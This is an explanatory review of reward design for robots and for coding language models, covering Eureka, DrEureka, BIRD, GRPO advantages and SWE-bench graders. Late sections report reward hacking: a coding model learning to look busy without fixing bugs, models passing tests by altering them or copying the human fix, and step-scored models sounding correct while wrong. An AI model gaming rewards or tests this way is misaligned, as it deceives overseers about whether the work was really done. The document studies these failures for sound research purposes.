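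The researchers used a falling weight on a rope to pull the standing robot with a set force for a set time. The policy with the freer reward withstood forward and backward pulls better. This fits their argument that a clock-based reward, which favours keeping the feet still while the robot stands, discourages the steps needed to recover. The freer policy sometimes survived a strong sideways pull but fell after a weaker one.

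They then kept the freer reward but lengthened the simulated pushes used in training from 20 milliseconds to between 200 and 500, like the real pulls. The new policy stayed upright in every test. So the reward had not caused the earlier falls, or at least better training could prevent them without a change to the reward.

The clock-trained policy matched the commanded walking speed more closely. At a commanded speed of 1 metre per second, the clock-trained robot averaged 1.04 and the freer one 1.13. The freer policy had walked slightly too slowly in simulation, and its speed rose about three times as much as the other's when moved to the real robot. The prescribed gait may have reduced the sim-to-real gap in walking speed, while making the robot easier to knock over.

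### Racing drones with sparse and dense rewards

*Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio, 2025) compared dense and sparse rewards more directly. The dense reward gave a drone credit at each step for getting closer to the next gate. The sparse reward gave credit mainly for passing gates and finishing laps, with more for doing so ahead of an opponent. It also penalised crashes and large rotation commands.

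In simulation without obstacles, a drone that trained alone flew faster with the dense reward than with the sparse one. The researchers then placed obstacles so that the drone had to move away from a gate before it could reach it. Like a distance bonus in a maze, the dense reward discouraged this detour. On the simpler track, the drone's success rate over 50 runs fell from 100 per cent to zero with the dense reward, but only to 98 per cent with the sparse one. On the harder track with obstacles, neither reward produced a successful run.

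In real flights, the researchers compared the dense-reward drone with one trained on the sparse reward against an opponent. Average speed differed between simulation and reality by 0.76 metres per second for the dense-reward drone and 0.43 for the sparse-reward drone, which also crashed less often.

Only the sparse-reward drone in this comparison had trained against an opponent, so the reward was not the only difference. Pasumarti and colleagues suggest that the opponent may act like domain randomisation by creating more varied situations. Competition alone probably does not explain the result, since a third drone trained with both an opponent and a dense reward transferred poorly. But the real-world tests included only three races per pairing, too few to settle how much the reward contributed.

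### Which smoothness term helps

Adding the right behaviour term can improve real performance. *What Matters in Learning A Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real RL Policy for Quadrotor Control?* (2024) compares several ways of making a drone's commands smoother, after tuning each one separately. The table gives the real drone's average distance from a figure-eight path, in centimetres:

| Method | Slow | Normal | Fast |
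|---|---|---|---|
| Penalise changes between commands | 1.6 | 2.8 | 5.1 |
| Penalise large commands | 4.4 | 6.6 | 11.0 |
| Penalise acceleration | 18.3 | 32.9 | Failed |
| Penalise jerk, the rate of change of acceleration | 2.4 | 4.7 | Failed |
| Clip extreme commands | 3.5 | 7.7 | 31.0 |
| Filter the commands | Failed | Failed | Failed |

All six methods encode the belief that a drone should fly smoothly, but only the penalty on changes between commands worked well at every speed. When the penalty had half its chosen weight, some fast flights failed, and larger weights made the drone less agile. The experiment supports adding this term and shows that a reasonable-looking alternative can fail at higher speeds.

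### The wrong drawer

The best-controlled comparison tests a learned reward rather than one written by an engineer. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm in simulation to open the middle one of several drawers. They trained one set of policies on scores from Robometer, a model that judges from camera images whether a robot has followed an instruction, and another on the simulator's own record of progress on the task. Both sets started from the same policy and used the same algorithm and amount of training.

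The researchers then ran three policies from each set on a real arm, with 40 trials per policy. The simulated percentages below come from adding the reported average changes to the starting rates, and for the two main rewards they cover five policies each:

| Training reward | Correct drawer: simulation | Correct drawer: real | Wrong drawer: simulation | Wrong drawer: real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
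| None (starting policy) | 17.2 | 10.8 | 14.1 | 8.3 |
| Robometer | 27.4 | 17.5 | 25.0 | 24.2 |
| Task completion | 31.1 | 20.0 | 15.7 | 10.0 |

The "wrong drawer" columns count only trials in which the arm failed to open the middle drawer. On the real arm, the two rewards gave similar success rates, but the Robometer policies opened the wrong drawer more than twice as often, a difference of 14.2 percentage points (95 per cent interval about 4 to 25). With either reward, the success rate was roughly ten points lower on the real arm than in simulation, but the Robometer policies opened the wrong drawer almost as often as they had in simulation.

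When the starting policy failed, it usually achieved very little, and Robometer correctly scored those attempts low. Opening the wrong drawer looked like progress and scored nearly as high as success. Training therefore turned some of the low-scoring failures into successes and others into wrong-drawer openings. An engineer tracking only the success rate would have seen it rise and had no reason to suspect the reward.

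Luo and colleagues fixed this without writing a new reward. They re-rendered the images from each simulated attempt with every object not named in the instruction returned to its original position, so opening another drawer no longer looked like progress. After training on scores from these images, the policies opened the correct drawer in 18.3 per cent of real trials and the wrong one in 10.8 per cent. Counting which drawer the simulated arm opened would also have revealed the fault before any real test.

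## Reward functions written by language models

Language models can write reward functions, which are short pieces of code. Since 2023, researchers have used these models to automate the trial and error by which most engineers arrive at a reward. An engineer who uses such a system does not write the reward terms, but still decides how to describe the task to the model and which score the system should try to raise. Either decision can determine whether the reward encodes expert behaviour.

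### The Eureka loop

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, had the language model GPT-4 write rewards for simulated robots. A search goes through these steps:

1. A program gives GPT-4 a short description of the task and the parts of the simulator's code that define what the robot can sense and do. If the task already has a reward, the program leaves it out.
2. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions in Python, each of which reports its terms separately.
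3. A reinforcement-learning algorithm trains a policy on every reward that runs without errors.
4. The program scores each policy with a fitness function, a fixed measure of how well the policy did the task.
5. It keeps the reward whose policy scored highest, and summarises how the fitness and each reward term changed during training.
6. GPT-4 reads the summary and writes 16 revised rewards.

Each search has five rounds of up to 16 training runs, and Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task, for a total of up to 400 training runs. The fitness function serves as the true reward, and GPT-4 writes the shaped reward. GPT-4 receives the fitness only as a list of scores.

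GPT-4 can't tell from a low fitness alone which term was at fault, so the summary helps it find out. If a term's value hardly changed during training, for example, the algorithm probably couldn't optimise it, and GPT-4 can rescale it, rewrite it or drop it. When the researchers removed the values of the individual terms from the summary, the average score on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6 per cent.

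These edits fit the reward to one learner. Ma and colleagues say they gave GPT-4 such detailed feedback partly because Booth and colleagues had found that a reward may suit one learner and not another. Ma's team tested all the final rewards for a task with the same algorithm and settings, so their results don't show how well the rewards would suit another learner.

On 24 of 29 simulated tasks (83 per cent), Eureka's rewards did at least as well as those written by the tasks' designers. The learning algorithm's settings had been tuned for the human rewards, which gave those rewards an advantage. But Eureka had a larger one, because it selected its rewards by the same measure used in the comparison.

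Most of Eureka's successful rewards correlated only weakly with the human ones, and the correlation was weaker on harder tasks. A few were negatively correlated with the human rewards but still trained much better policies. Ma and colleagues suggest that people usually know which quantities matter but are less good at combining them. They support this with some searches that started from a human reward. The resulting rewards outperformed both the human reward and those from an ordinary Eureka search on every task they tried, even when the human reward was poor.

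Another of their experiments showed that the fitness function can also omit qualities that people value. They taught a simulated humanoid to run by giving GPT-4 written comments on its movement instead of the automatic summary. Twenty people who had not worked on the project then compared videos of this humanoid with videos of one trained on Eureka's best reward. A large majority preferred the one trained with comments, although it ran slightly slower. Ma and colleagues describe its gait as safer and more stable, qualities that the fitness function did not measure.

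### A gait that worked only in simulation

Eureka's search assumes that the policy will stay in the simulator, which is a problem for real robots. As *DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) explains, a policy can often raise its simulated score by overworking the motors or moving unnaturally, so a search for the highest score tends to filter out rewards that penalise those behaviours.

They tested this on a Unitree Go1, the model of four-legged robot that Dowdy and Chagas Vaz later trained with 19 reward terms. The task was to run at 2 metres per second, and the real robot was tested on a five-metre track. With the original Eureka prompt, which gave only the target speed, GPT-4 wrote a reward with three terms: a bonus for matching the speed, a penalty for abrupt changes in the commands and a penalty for rotating the body. The simulated robot reached 1.83 metres per second with three of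 its feet and its hip dragging along the ground. The real robot fell forward at the starting line, so its speed was 0.0 metres per second.

The researchers then added a safety instruction to the prompt. It explained that the policy would run on a real robot and should be "as steady and stable as possible", with small changes between commands. The torso should stay level and about 34 centimetres high, and the legs should move smoothly and keep away from their joint limits. With this prompt, GPT-4 wrote

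r = e^(−|v − 2|) × e^(−5|h − 0.34|) × e^(−5g) × L × e^(−0.1a)

where v is the forward speed in metres per second, h is the height of the torso in metres, g measures its tilt and a measures the change between commands. L is 1 if every joint is within its range and 0 if any is not.

Because the factors multiply, speed cannot make up for bad posture. If a dragging robot's torso were 15 centimetres too low, the height factor would be e^(−0.75) ≈ 0.47, and the robot would lose more than half its reward however well it matched the target speed. The reward written without the safety instruction has no height term, so the same posture would not reduce it.

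The new policy ran at 1.70 metres per second in simulation and 1.21 on the track. The safety instruction lowered the speed in simulation by 0.13 metres per second, but cut the sim-to-real gap from 1.83 to 0.49. Neither policy trained with domain randomisation, so the difference comes from the rewards. But this compares only two rewards, one from each prompt, and another search without the instruction might have found a usable gait by luck.

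### Separating the reward from the randomisation

DrEureka also has GPT-4 choose the settings for domain randomisation. A program first tests the policy trained on the new reward, changing one simulator setting at a time, such as friction, to find the range over which the policy still succeeds. GPT-4 receives these ranges, decides which settings to randomise, and usually picks a narrower range for each. The policy succeeded at friction values from 0 to 10, for example, and in one case GPT-4 chose 0.5 to 5. It also gave the ground little bounce because the task was to run.

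The researchers had GPT-4 produce 16 such configurations, trained policies with each, and tested them all on the real track. Speeds are in metres per second, with the standard deviation across training runs and trials:

| Reward | Randomisation | Speed on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no safety instruction | None | 0.00 |
| GPT-4, with safety instruction | None | 1.21 ± 0.39 |
| GPT-4, with safety instruction | Human design | 1.35 ± 0.16 |
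| GPT-4, with safety instruction | GPT-4, average of 16 | 1.66 ± 0.25 |
| GPT-4, with safety instruction | GPT-4, best of 16 | 1.83 ± 0.07 |
| Human design | Human design | 1.32 ± 0.44 |

With the human-designed randomisation, the GPT-4 reward gave 1.35 and the human reward 1.32, which is no real difference given the spread. So the lead over the human design, 1.83 to 1.32, comes almost entirely from better randomisation, which made the robot faster. The robot still needed the safety instruction to walk at all.

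Even that lead comes partly from how the researchers ran the comparison. They picked the best of 16 configurations by its speed on the real track, so the average of 1.66 metres per second is a better guide to what an engineer would get from a single attempt. The human-designed policy had also trained to follow a range of speeds, whereas DrEureka's policies trained only for 2 metres per second. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that they have no method for choosing the most promising policy before hardware tests, a problem Khor and Weng later studied on humanoids.

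The table doesn't include a policy trained on the human-written reward with GPT-4's randomisation, and such a policy might have done just as well. It also doesn't include one trained with randomisation on the reward written without the safety instruction, so it is unclear whether varying the physics would have been enough to discourage the dragging gait.

When GPT-4 chose the randomisation without the measured ranges, 15 of the 16 configurations produced jerky, dangerous policies, many of which immediately tripped the robot's motor protection. But the ranges were not enough by themselves. Policies trained with random choices within them averaged only 0.98 metres per second, so GPT-4's general knowledge of physics evidently helped as well.

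### Expert behaviour in a prompt

A person wrote the paragraph of requirements that DrEureka gave to GPT-4, although Ma and colleagues describe the method as working without human supervision. Without that paragraph, the robot fell instead of walking. The paragraph describes expert behaviour. Its requirements for height, level posture, joint limits and small changes between commands match four of the 12 terms in the human-written reward for the same robot. GPT-4 turned these requirements into a formula and weighted them.

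This still saves work, because describing a steady gait is much easier than tuning a dozen weights. The prompt also specified less than many hand-written rewards do, leaving open which feet should touch down together and how long each should stay in the air.

A prompt can also be too specific. This one gave the torso's height as a vertical position in the simulator, and GPT-4 used that position in the reward. The position equals the torso's height above the ground only where the ground is flat. This was harmless for this task, but if an engineer reused the reward to train a robot on a ramp, a robot that had climbed half a metre would keep only e^(−2.5), or about 8 per cent, of its reward.

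In a second task, a robot hand had to rotate a cube, and the prompt included knowledge about both the hand and the simulator. It specified a rotation speed of around 0.25 radians per second, because the simulator measured very fast spins inaccurately, and a penalty when the fingers strayed far from their starting position. In 20 seconds, DrEureka's best policy turned the real cube 9.4 radians on average, compared with 3.2 for the human-designed policy. All of DrEureka's policies together averaged 4.7 radians and held the cube for an average of 16 seconds, while the human-designed policy held it for the full 20.

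The most demanding task was balancing the Go1 on a yoga ball. The researchers prompted GPT-4 to put safety ahead of performance, penalise jittery movement and keep any torque penalty very small. The simulator could represent only a rigid ball, so they also told GPT-4 that the real one was soft and bouncy. GPT-4 then set wide ranges for the ball's bounciness and friction. In the lab, the robot stayed on the real ball for 15 seconds on average. It also operated outdoors for more than four minutes, including after someone kicked the ball and while the ball was losing air.

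In the lab, a person held the robot on a horizontal leash that kept it within a safe area but didn't hold it up. The average in simulation was 11 seconds, but those trials included random pushes and altered physics, so the difference between the two figures doesn't measure a sim-to-real gap. The result does show that a policy can tolerate a substantial error in the physics if its training is varied enough, even when no simulator setting is correct.

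### Six methods and thirty design choices

Researchers have since proposed changes to nearly every step of the Eureka loop. In October 2026, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduced BIRD, a benchmark that runs such methods in a common framework. The paper compared six methods on simulated arms, simple walking and swimming bodies, a care robot and a humanoid. Five of the methods trained 40 policies per search, and the sixth trained four.

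A method called REvolve did best on three of the four groups of tasks. It keeps several populations of rewards instead of building on the single best one. The methods showed no other consistent ranking.

The researchers then tested 30 individual design choices by switching each one on in existing methods. Four clearly helped:

- judging each reward by whether its policy succeeds at the task;
- giving the language model summarised feedback;
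- letting it see the last four exchanges;
- keeping the version of each policy that earned the highest return on its own reward, instead of the last version.

With 30 intervals at the 95 per cent level, chance alone would produce slightly less than one apparent benefit on average, so most of the four are probably real. The other 26 effects were small or uncertain, including that of adding advice about reward design to the prompt. Feedback on each reward term also showed no clear benefit, although it had seemed important in Eureka. The two studies used different language models and mostly different tasks, and BIRD's test covered only nine tasks, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

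Another analysis tested whether repeated revision brings a generated reward closer to the benchmark's reference reward. It used EPIC distance, which ignores potential-based shaping and is 0 for rewards with the same best policies and about 0.7 for unrelated ones. On the arm tasks, the generated rewards were 0.2 to 0.3 away from the reference rewards, and five rounds of revision increased the distance very slightly. Closeness to the reference reward had almost no correlation with how well the resulting policy performed.

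The search over reward functions improves policies without recovering the benchmark designer's formula. That is good if the formula encoded unnecessary habits, but it also means that a rising score doesn't show that the language model is getting closer to what the designer wanted.

### High scores for strange walking

To find out what the high scores meant, two of the study's authors rated 257 video clips of simulated policies. They judged whether the robot in each clip had completed the task and, for most clips, whether its behaviour was natural, meaning that it did the task as they would have expected. They did not know which method had produced a clip, but they knew the purpose of the study, and only a small share of the clips had ratings from both.

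The humanoid tasks were walking and crawling, both from the HumanoidBench benchmark. The reference reward for walking multiplies together terms for an upright, standing posture, a forward speed near 1 metre per second and low effort. The reward for crawling replaces the posture terms with ones for keeping the body low and staying inside a tunnel. Of 67 trained policies, nine earned more than 75 per cent of the reference reward. The raters judged the movement of all nine unnatural, and some flailed frantically.

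The raters also disliked the policies that scored badly, and 70 of their 73 naturalness ratings for the humanoid were the lowest possible. The study therefore shows that a high score did not guarantee recognisable walking, but it cannot show that pursuing a higher score made the movement worse.

Two policies that the researchers scripted by hand provide better evidence. They made the humanoid hop while facing backwards or rock in place, and earned about as much reference reward as the trained policies. Since they involved no learning, an odd training run cannot explain their scores. The formulas themselves reward behaviour that few people would call walking or crawling.

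All of this took place in simulation. An unnatural gait isn't necessarily a problem if the robot gets where it is going safely, but the Go1's dragging gait failed on the real robot, and Escontrela and colleagues thought their A1's vibrating gait was too violent to try. An engineer who saw a humanoid hop backwards in simulation would have good reason to hesitate before running the policy on hardware.

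One of the care robot's policies for scratching a patient's itch scored well on the reference reward. But at one point it pressed on the simulated arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, which is roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain.

### What designers take for granted

The rewards in this section fail because they leave out something the designer assumed, whereas in most of the earlier cases the designer had written too much of a solution into the reward. A person asked to scratch an itch knows not to crush the arm, and a person asked to walk will face forwards, so nobody thinks to mention these requirements. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* notes that task descriptions usually leave much of the method unstated. Likewise, if the parcel robot earned reward only for deliveries, it could throw the parcels through the door.

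This is consistent with the textbook advice to reward outcomes. An injured arm is an outcome for the patient, so the force on it belongs in the true reward, and leaving it out is what Knox and colleagues call a missing attribute. It is less clear whether hopping backwards is a matter of outcome or method. The direction a robot faces is a detail of method if the robot only has to reach the other side of a room, but it is part of the task if the robot has to look where it is going or work among people.

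A reward can include a term for the right quantity and still give a harmful policy a high score. The care benchmark's reference reward already included contact force, but the policy that hurt the arm still scored well on it. That policy scored poorly on the benchmark's separate reward based on human preferences. A second measure can expose a fault like this without any change to the training reward.

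Watching a video is a less reliable check. On the care tasks, the raters scored completion at 0.45 out of 1 on average, while the benchmark's own measure averaged 0.24. The robot's arm reached the patient and held a plausible pose, but at that camera distance the raters often couldn't tell whether the tool was touching its target, let alone how hard. Their completion ratings correlated with the benchmark score at 0.78 for the simulated arms, but only 0.36 for the care robot and 0.26 for the humanoid.

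Some reward-writing systems use a model that judges images in place of a fitness function, so the judge's errors matter in practice. BIRD's image judge was about as accurate as human raters on poor policies, but on good ones its average error was 0.42, against about 0.23 for people. Its judgements are therefore least reliable when the search chooses between a good policy and a better one. The researchers suspect that stronger search methods will widen the gap between a policy's score and its naturalness unless naturalness is part of the objective, but they have not tested this.

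### Reward terms copied from public code

A language model can also reuse reward terms that engineers wrote for another robot. *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (Khandelwal and Gupta, 2026) documents more than 70 experiments in which the language model Claude worked on a walking policy for a simulated four-legged robot, the DHAV1. A person set broad goals, such as consulting public code for rough terrain. Claude read the code, edited the rewards, started training runs, stopped the ones that hung and decided what to try next.

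In the seventh round of experiments, it copied four terms from a public project. The terms rewarded a diagonal gait, evenly timed steps, symmetrical joint movement and keeping the feet on the ground when the robot had no command to move. They encode another team's idea of good walking, and nobody had shown that they suited this robot. Some of the first settings were so strong that the robot never learned to walk.

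Claude then tuned the weights over several more rounds, and Khandelwal and Gupta conclude that lowering the weight of the gait term improved speed tracking because it gave the policy more freedom. Their evidence for this is weak. In the clearest comparison, the weight was halved from 1 to 0.5, and the reported error went from 0.27 to 0.271. Reducing it further to 0.25 in a later configuration raised the error from 0.263 to 0.272.

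Repeat runs of the best configuration gave the same error to three decimal places, 0.263. Such exact agreement suggests that the runs shared a random seed. If they did, they do not show how much the error varies by chance, and differences of 0.01 may mean little. The researchers instead take the agreement as strong evidence that the search had converged.

When Claude raised the weights on speed tracking, the total reward rose from 153.4 to 174.1, but only because the weights were larger. The tracking error got worse, from 0.263 to 0.282. An automated search that compared total rewards would have kept the worse policy, which is why Eureka needs a fitness function that stays fixed when the reward changes.

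The best policies also used a weight of −10 for both body height and tilt, as did an early run that collapsed completely. That run penalised contact forces more strongly, and other terms differed too. Whether a weight is too large depends on the rest of the reward, so a term and weight copied from another project will probably need further tuning.

Claude also copied the public project's terrain, switching to its mixture of rough ground and slopes after boxes and stairs repeatedly froze the simulator. The final policies therefore never trained on stairs, where a fixed diagonal gait may be unhelpful. The study reports no tests on a physical robot.

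Even when a language model writes a reward from scratch, it may be repeating conventions from public code in its training data. Ma and colleagues consider this unlikely for Eureka's tasks, because they were released around or after the time GPT-4's training data ended. DrEureka argues that GPT-4 had not memorised the human-designed randomisation for its tasks, because the model chose badly when it wasn't given the measured ranges. Neither argument rules out more general habits, such as penalising changes from one command to the next in almost every walking reward.

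### Tests on hardware

In *When the World Is the Test Suite* (November 2026), Li, Luo and colleagues surveyed programs that language models write for robots, including reward functions. They found that researchers rarely measure whether success in simulation carries over to the robot. They also noted that few reward-writing systems choose randomisation ranges as DrEureka does, so it is not known whether other systems would benefit from doing so as DrEureka did.

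The survey describes several rewards that encouraged the wrong behaviour. One was meant to make a robot fold a chair but encouraged it to unfold the chair. In another case, the search for a reward produced pushing when the task was to pick something up. Anyone watching the simulation could have caught these mistakes without a physical test.

HARBOR, one of the systems with hardware results, uses language-model agents to write the reward, the simulated task and the training scripts. Its developers tested policies from four simulation platforms on four real tasks, with ten trials per task. Policies from one platform succeeded in at most two trials on any task, while those from the other three succeeded in four to nine. The weak policies had mostly done badly in simulation too, which the developers attribute to HARBOR's difficulty finding stable physics settings on that platform. Since the whole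 training setup changed between platforms, the results don't isolate the effect of the generated rewards.

Researchers can also test a reward on real data without training a policy. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) applied generated rewards to recordings of a real robot under human control, some successful and some not, in tasks such as picking up a cube and lifting a pot. A good reward should score a successful recording higher than an unsuccessful one. Rewards that a language model wrote in a single attempt did so for about 54 per cent of pairs, where guessing would give 50. Guiding the language model with a causal model raised the figure to about 96 per cent.

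The unguided rewards were first drafts, written without the rounds of feedback that Eureka provides, so they probably understate what a full search would achieve. Like Muslimani and colleagues' coefficient, the test checks a reward only against the behaviour in its sample. People controlled the robot in every recording, so the failures were ones that people make. A reward could rank all the recordings correctly and still give a high score to a movement that no human operator would try.

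## A coding model rewarded for the steps of a repair

Engineers also use reinforcement learning to train language models to fix software. Like robot designers, they can reward the result or the steps that usually lead to it. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes six attempts to train such a model. The model had almost nothing to learn from when only a working repair earned reward. Training eventually became stable when routine steps earned points too, but the model fixed essentially no more bugs than before.

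### Six training runs

Verma trained Qwen3-14B, a language model with 14 billion parameters, on about 280 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from public software projects. The model worked in a container, an isolated computing environment where it could run commands, edit files and read the output. When it finished, a program ran the project's tests. In the first run, SW1, the reward was 1 if the tests passed and 0 if not.

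The model seldom fixed a bug, so almost every attempt earned 0. Within 30 training steps its entropy, a measure of how varied its choices are, fell from 0.42 to 0.03. Its outputs shrank to about four tokens (words or pieces of words). Verma then revised the setup five times:

| Run | Main changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SW1 | Pass-or-fail reward | Collapsed within 30 steps |
| SW2 | Limits on updates that narrow the model's choices, and a penalty for drifting from the original model | Survived, with swings in entropy |
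| SW3 | Stronger versions of both | Stable entropy, falling reward |
| SW4 | Points for activity, and a different way of averaging over long outputs | First stable reward signal, then overfitting |
| SW5 | More tasks, constant learning rate | Collapsed at steps 18 to 22 |
| SW6 | Falling learning rate, stronger limits, at most 10 turns per attempt | Stable for 146 steps without learning |

From SW4 onwards, an attempt earned points for steps such as editing a file, running the tests and producing a change to the code, whether or not the change fixed anything. In SW6 the average reward was 0.196 at step 16 and 0.181 at step 146. The highest reward, about 0.37, came on the same tasks as before. Only about 5 per cent of attempts passed any test.

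If those last figures describe the same attempts, the ones that passed a test contributed at most 0.05 × 0.37 ≈ 0.02 to the average of 0.18. About nine tenths of the reward therefore came from attempts that passed no test. An automatic check could have missed this. The check that Wang and colleagues used on their grid worlds raises an alarm when the average shaped reward exceeds 0.5 and success stays below 20 per cent, and SW6's average reward never came near 0.5.

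Verma concludes that the model learned to look busy: it made more edits, ran more tests and changed more, but repaired no more bugs. The numbers are better evidence that repairs didn't increase than that activity did. If the model had learned to do more of what earned points, its average reward should have risen, but it fell slightly. The model may have picked up these habits before step 16, or gains on one reward term may have offset losses on another. Verma doesn't report the counts of edits or test runs that would settle the question.

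The activity points are also only one possible cause. Verma ranks the sparse reward first among six causes, and ranks the badly chosen points equally with the limited ability of a 14-billion-parameter model. No run repeats SW6 without the points. The stable signal in SW4 can't be credited to the points alone either, because that run also changed the averaging.

### How a small bonus becomes a full-strength update

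Verma used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which has the model attempt each task several times and compares the attempts with one another. Each attempt gets an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes the choices in an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The table shows four possible groups of eight attempts, with 1 point for fixing the bug and, where there is a bonus, 0.1 for running the tests:

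| Group | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fail, no bonus | 0 | 0 | 0 for all eight |
| All fail, four earn the bonus | 0.05 | 0.05 | +1 for those four, −1 for the rest |
| Four fix the bug, no bonus | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 for those four, −1 for the rest |
| Four earn the bonus, and one of them fixes the bug | 0.175 | 0.35 | +2.6 for the repair, −0.2 for the other three that ran tests, −0.5 for the rest |

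In the first group, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing. In the second, running the tests produces the same advantages as fixing the bug does in the third. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the bonus, so cutting the bonus to 0.01 would not change these advantages.

In the last group, which contains a real repair, the repair gets by far the largest advantage, and training slightly discourages the attempts that only ran the tests. But such groups are uncommon when the model rarely succeeds. Even if every attempt that passed a test in SW6 had fixed its bug, and successes were spread evenly, about 66 per cent of groups (0.95⁸) would contain no repair. The real share was probably higher, because attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. In most groups, then, the model would learn only from the reward of 0.1, which a designer may think of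 as a small hint compared with the reward of 1 for a repair.

Running the tests is a good habit for a programmer, but the model is rewarded for running them whatever it does with the results. In an earlier case, a simulated bicycle similarly received reward for heading towards a goal it never reached.

A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division. The advantages would then be ±0.05 in the second group and ±0.5 in the third, so the hint would stay ten times weaker than the prize. This would reduce the problem but not remove it, because many small updates in the same direction can still add up. Verma's list of changes between runs doesn't include this one.

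Another remedy is to give the bonus only when the result is good. Verma did this with a smaller model that answered questions by searching. When the reward was a plain sum, the model improved on secondary terms such as search cost, but its share of exactly correct answers fell. Verma then multiplied the secondary terms by a factor that is zero for a wrong answer, so wrong answers earned no reward from them.

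The same rule would not have helped in the software runs. There were almost no repairs, so the rule would multiply nearly every bonus by zero, and the groups would go back to eight scores of zero. For tasks like these, Verma suggests rewarding progress that a program can verify. On a web form, for example, the model would earn points when the fields contain the right values, but not for clicking on them.

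### Steps that a program can check

*SWE-MILE* (Cui, Zhou et al., 2026) applies this idea to software. It gives each stage of an attempt a score, called a potential, which has two parts. The first is the share of relevant files that the model has found. A file counts as 0.2 when its name appears in search results and as 1 when the model has read it. The second is the share of the bug's failing tests that now pass, minus a penalty for breaking tests that passed before. The reward for each step is the change in the potential. Rereading a file therefore earns no reward, and a model that breaks a test to repair it later only regains the reward it lost by breaking it.

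The weights are small, at 0.05 for files and 0.2 for tests. Cui and colleagues add this credit to the advantage for the final result, which always lies between −1 and 1. They don't divide by the standard deviation, so a step worth 0.05 keeps that value in a group of eight failures.

Ng and colleagues' theorem on potential-based shaping inspired this design, but its guarantee doesn't apply here. The theorem requires the potential to return to zero at the end, whereas an attempt that ends with half the failing tests fixed keeps its credit. Strict potential-based bonuses would also have no effect if engineers only added them to each attempt's total reward, because GRPO, like the method used to evolve robots, compares totals from the same starting point. The bonuses can help only if training credits individual steps, as it does here.

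For a second kind of task, writing a whole program from scratch, the system counts the tests passed and limits each step's credit to a gain of three tests or a loss of six. In principle, a model could exploit these limits by breaking 20 tests in one edit, which loses credit for only six, and then repairing them three at a time to regain credit for all 20. This should not work in practice, because the credit for each step counts later gains at less than a fifth of their value, so the edit that breaks the tests still receives negative credit.

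Cui and colleagues report substantial improvements on both kinds of task. Their reward still contains some expert knowledge, because the relevant files can be those that a human programmer changed to fix the bug. A model that finds a good repair in other files misses that part of the reward, which is at most 0.05.

Engineers can also judge steps without deciding in advance which ones are good. In *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) return to a few points in an attempt, have the model take a different action there, and let it continue to the end. They use the difference between the two final results as the advantage of the original step. With the same hardware and training time, a model trained this way solved 41.7 per cent of tasks on SWE-bench Verified, a screened version of the benchmark, compared with 36.7 per cent for one trained using GRPO with a reward for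 the result alone. Engineers can evidently get some of the benefit expected of step rewards without encoding any behaviour.

### Rewarding steps or results

Developers face the same choice when they train language models to reason or act over many steps. Rewards for results have been popular since DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025. *A Survey on Agentic Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the model's developers scored it with fixed rules partly because a model can learn to exploit a learned judge. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) reports that rewards based on running the code remain the most common kind for software. These rewards reflect the goal accurately but are often sparse, while denser substitutes may not preserve correct behaviour.

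Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, argue that every added shaping term gives the model something new to exploit. They also argue that a model rewarded only for the result can reach the right answer for the wrong reasons. The more common complaint, which *RSPO* (2026) also makes, is that training on final results alone often converges slowly. The methods it reviews for rewarding intermediate steps can speed up training, but their rewards may conflict with the final result.

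Many of these methods use a process reward model, a second model trained to judge each step of a solution. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites work by Lightman and colleagues in which supervising each step was highly effective for mathematics. The textbook also warns that a model rewarded for plausible-looking steps may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable.

According to Yang and colleagues, Cheng and colleagues traced much of this exploitation to adding up the step scores. Suppose one solution has three sound steps scoring 0.9 each, and another has five such steps and a fatal error scoring 0.1. The sums are 2.7 and 4.6, so the wrong solution wins. If each solution is instead scored by its lowest-scoring step, the sound one wins by 0.9 to 0.1, and extra steps no longer raise the score. Cheng and colleagues found that using the minimum substantially reduced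 the exploitation.

Rewarding results also has loopholes. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) points out that software tests normally check only the final state of the code. A model can pass them by finding the original human fix online or by changing the tests. To block these shortcuts, a designer needs some rules about how the model behaves while it makes the repair.

### Passing the tests and satisfying maintainers

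Commands and files in a training container work much as they do on a programmer's computer, so a coding model does not face the sim-to-real gap that robots do. The gap is instead between passing the grader's fixed set of tests and giving the user a change that works and suits the project. Verma's model seldom passed the tests, so this gap hardly affected it.

Rewarding a model for the steps of a repair is only one possible cause of the gap. The studies that measure the gap cover models trained in different ways, so they can't isolate the effect of these rewards. They also show that tests miss things that matter to maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts.

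In one code review, a maintainer objected that a working change would alter an interface other programs relied on, and recommended an extra parameter instead. *SWE-Gate* (2026), which describes this case, reports that maintainers frequently ask for more than working code. It turns such requirements into separate tests, across 303 tasks from 75 projects, so a repair can pass the ordinary tests and still fail the maintainer's requirements. The extra tests only approximate a maintainer's judgement, because a maintainer may object to something no test covers.

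Some repairs pass the tests but are wrong. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites two earlier studies of SWE-bench. In one, 12.75 per cent of 251 patches from a GPT-4 system passed but were incorrect. In the other, an average of 7.8 per cent of the passing patches from three systems on SWE-bench Verified were incorrect.

Graders also reject correct solutions. *SWE-Cycle* (2026) examined 3,267 cases in which test scripts disagreed with an automated judge that also analyses the code. The scripts were too strict in 36 per cent of these cases and too lenient in 27 per cent, and in another 33 per cent the evaluation itself broke down. One script failed a repair to the database Valkey because the repair differed from the human fix, although the two were equivalent. A model trained on that script would learn to avoid a correct solution.

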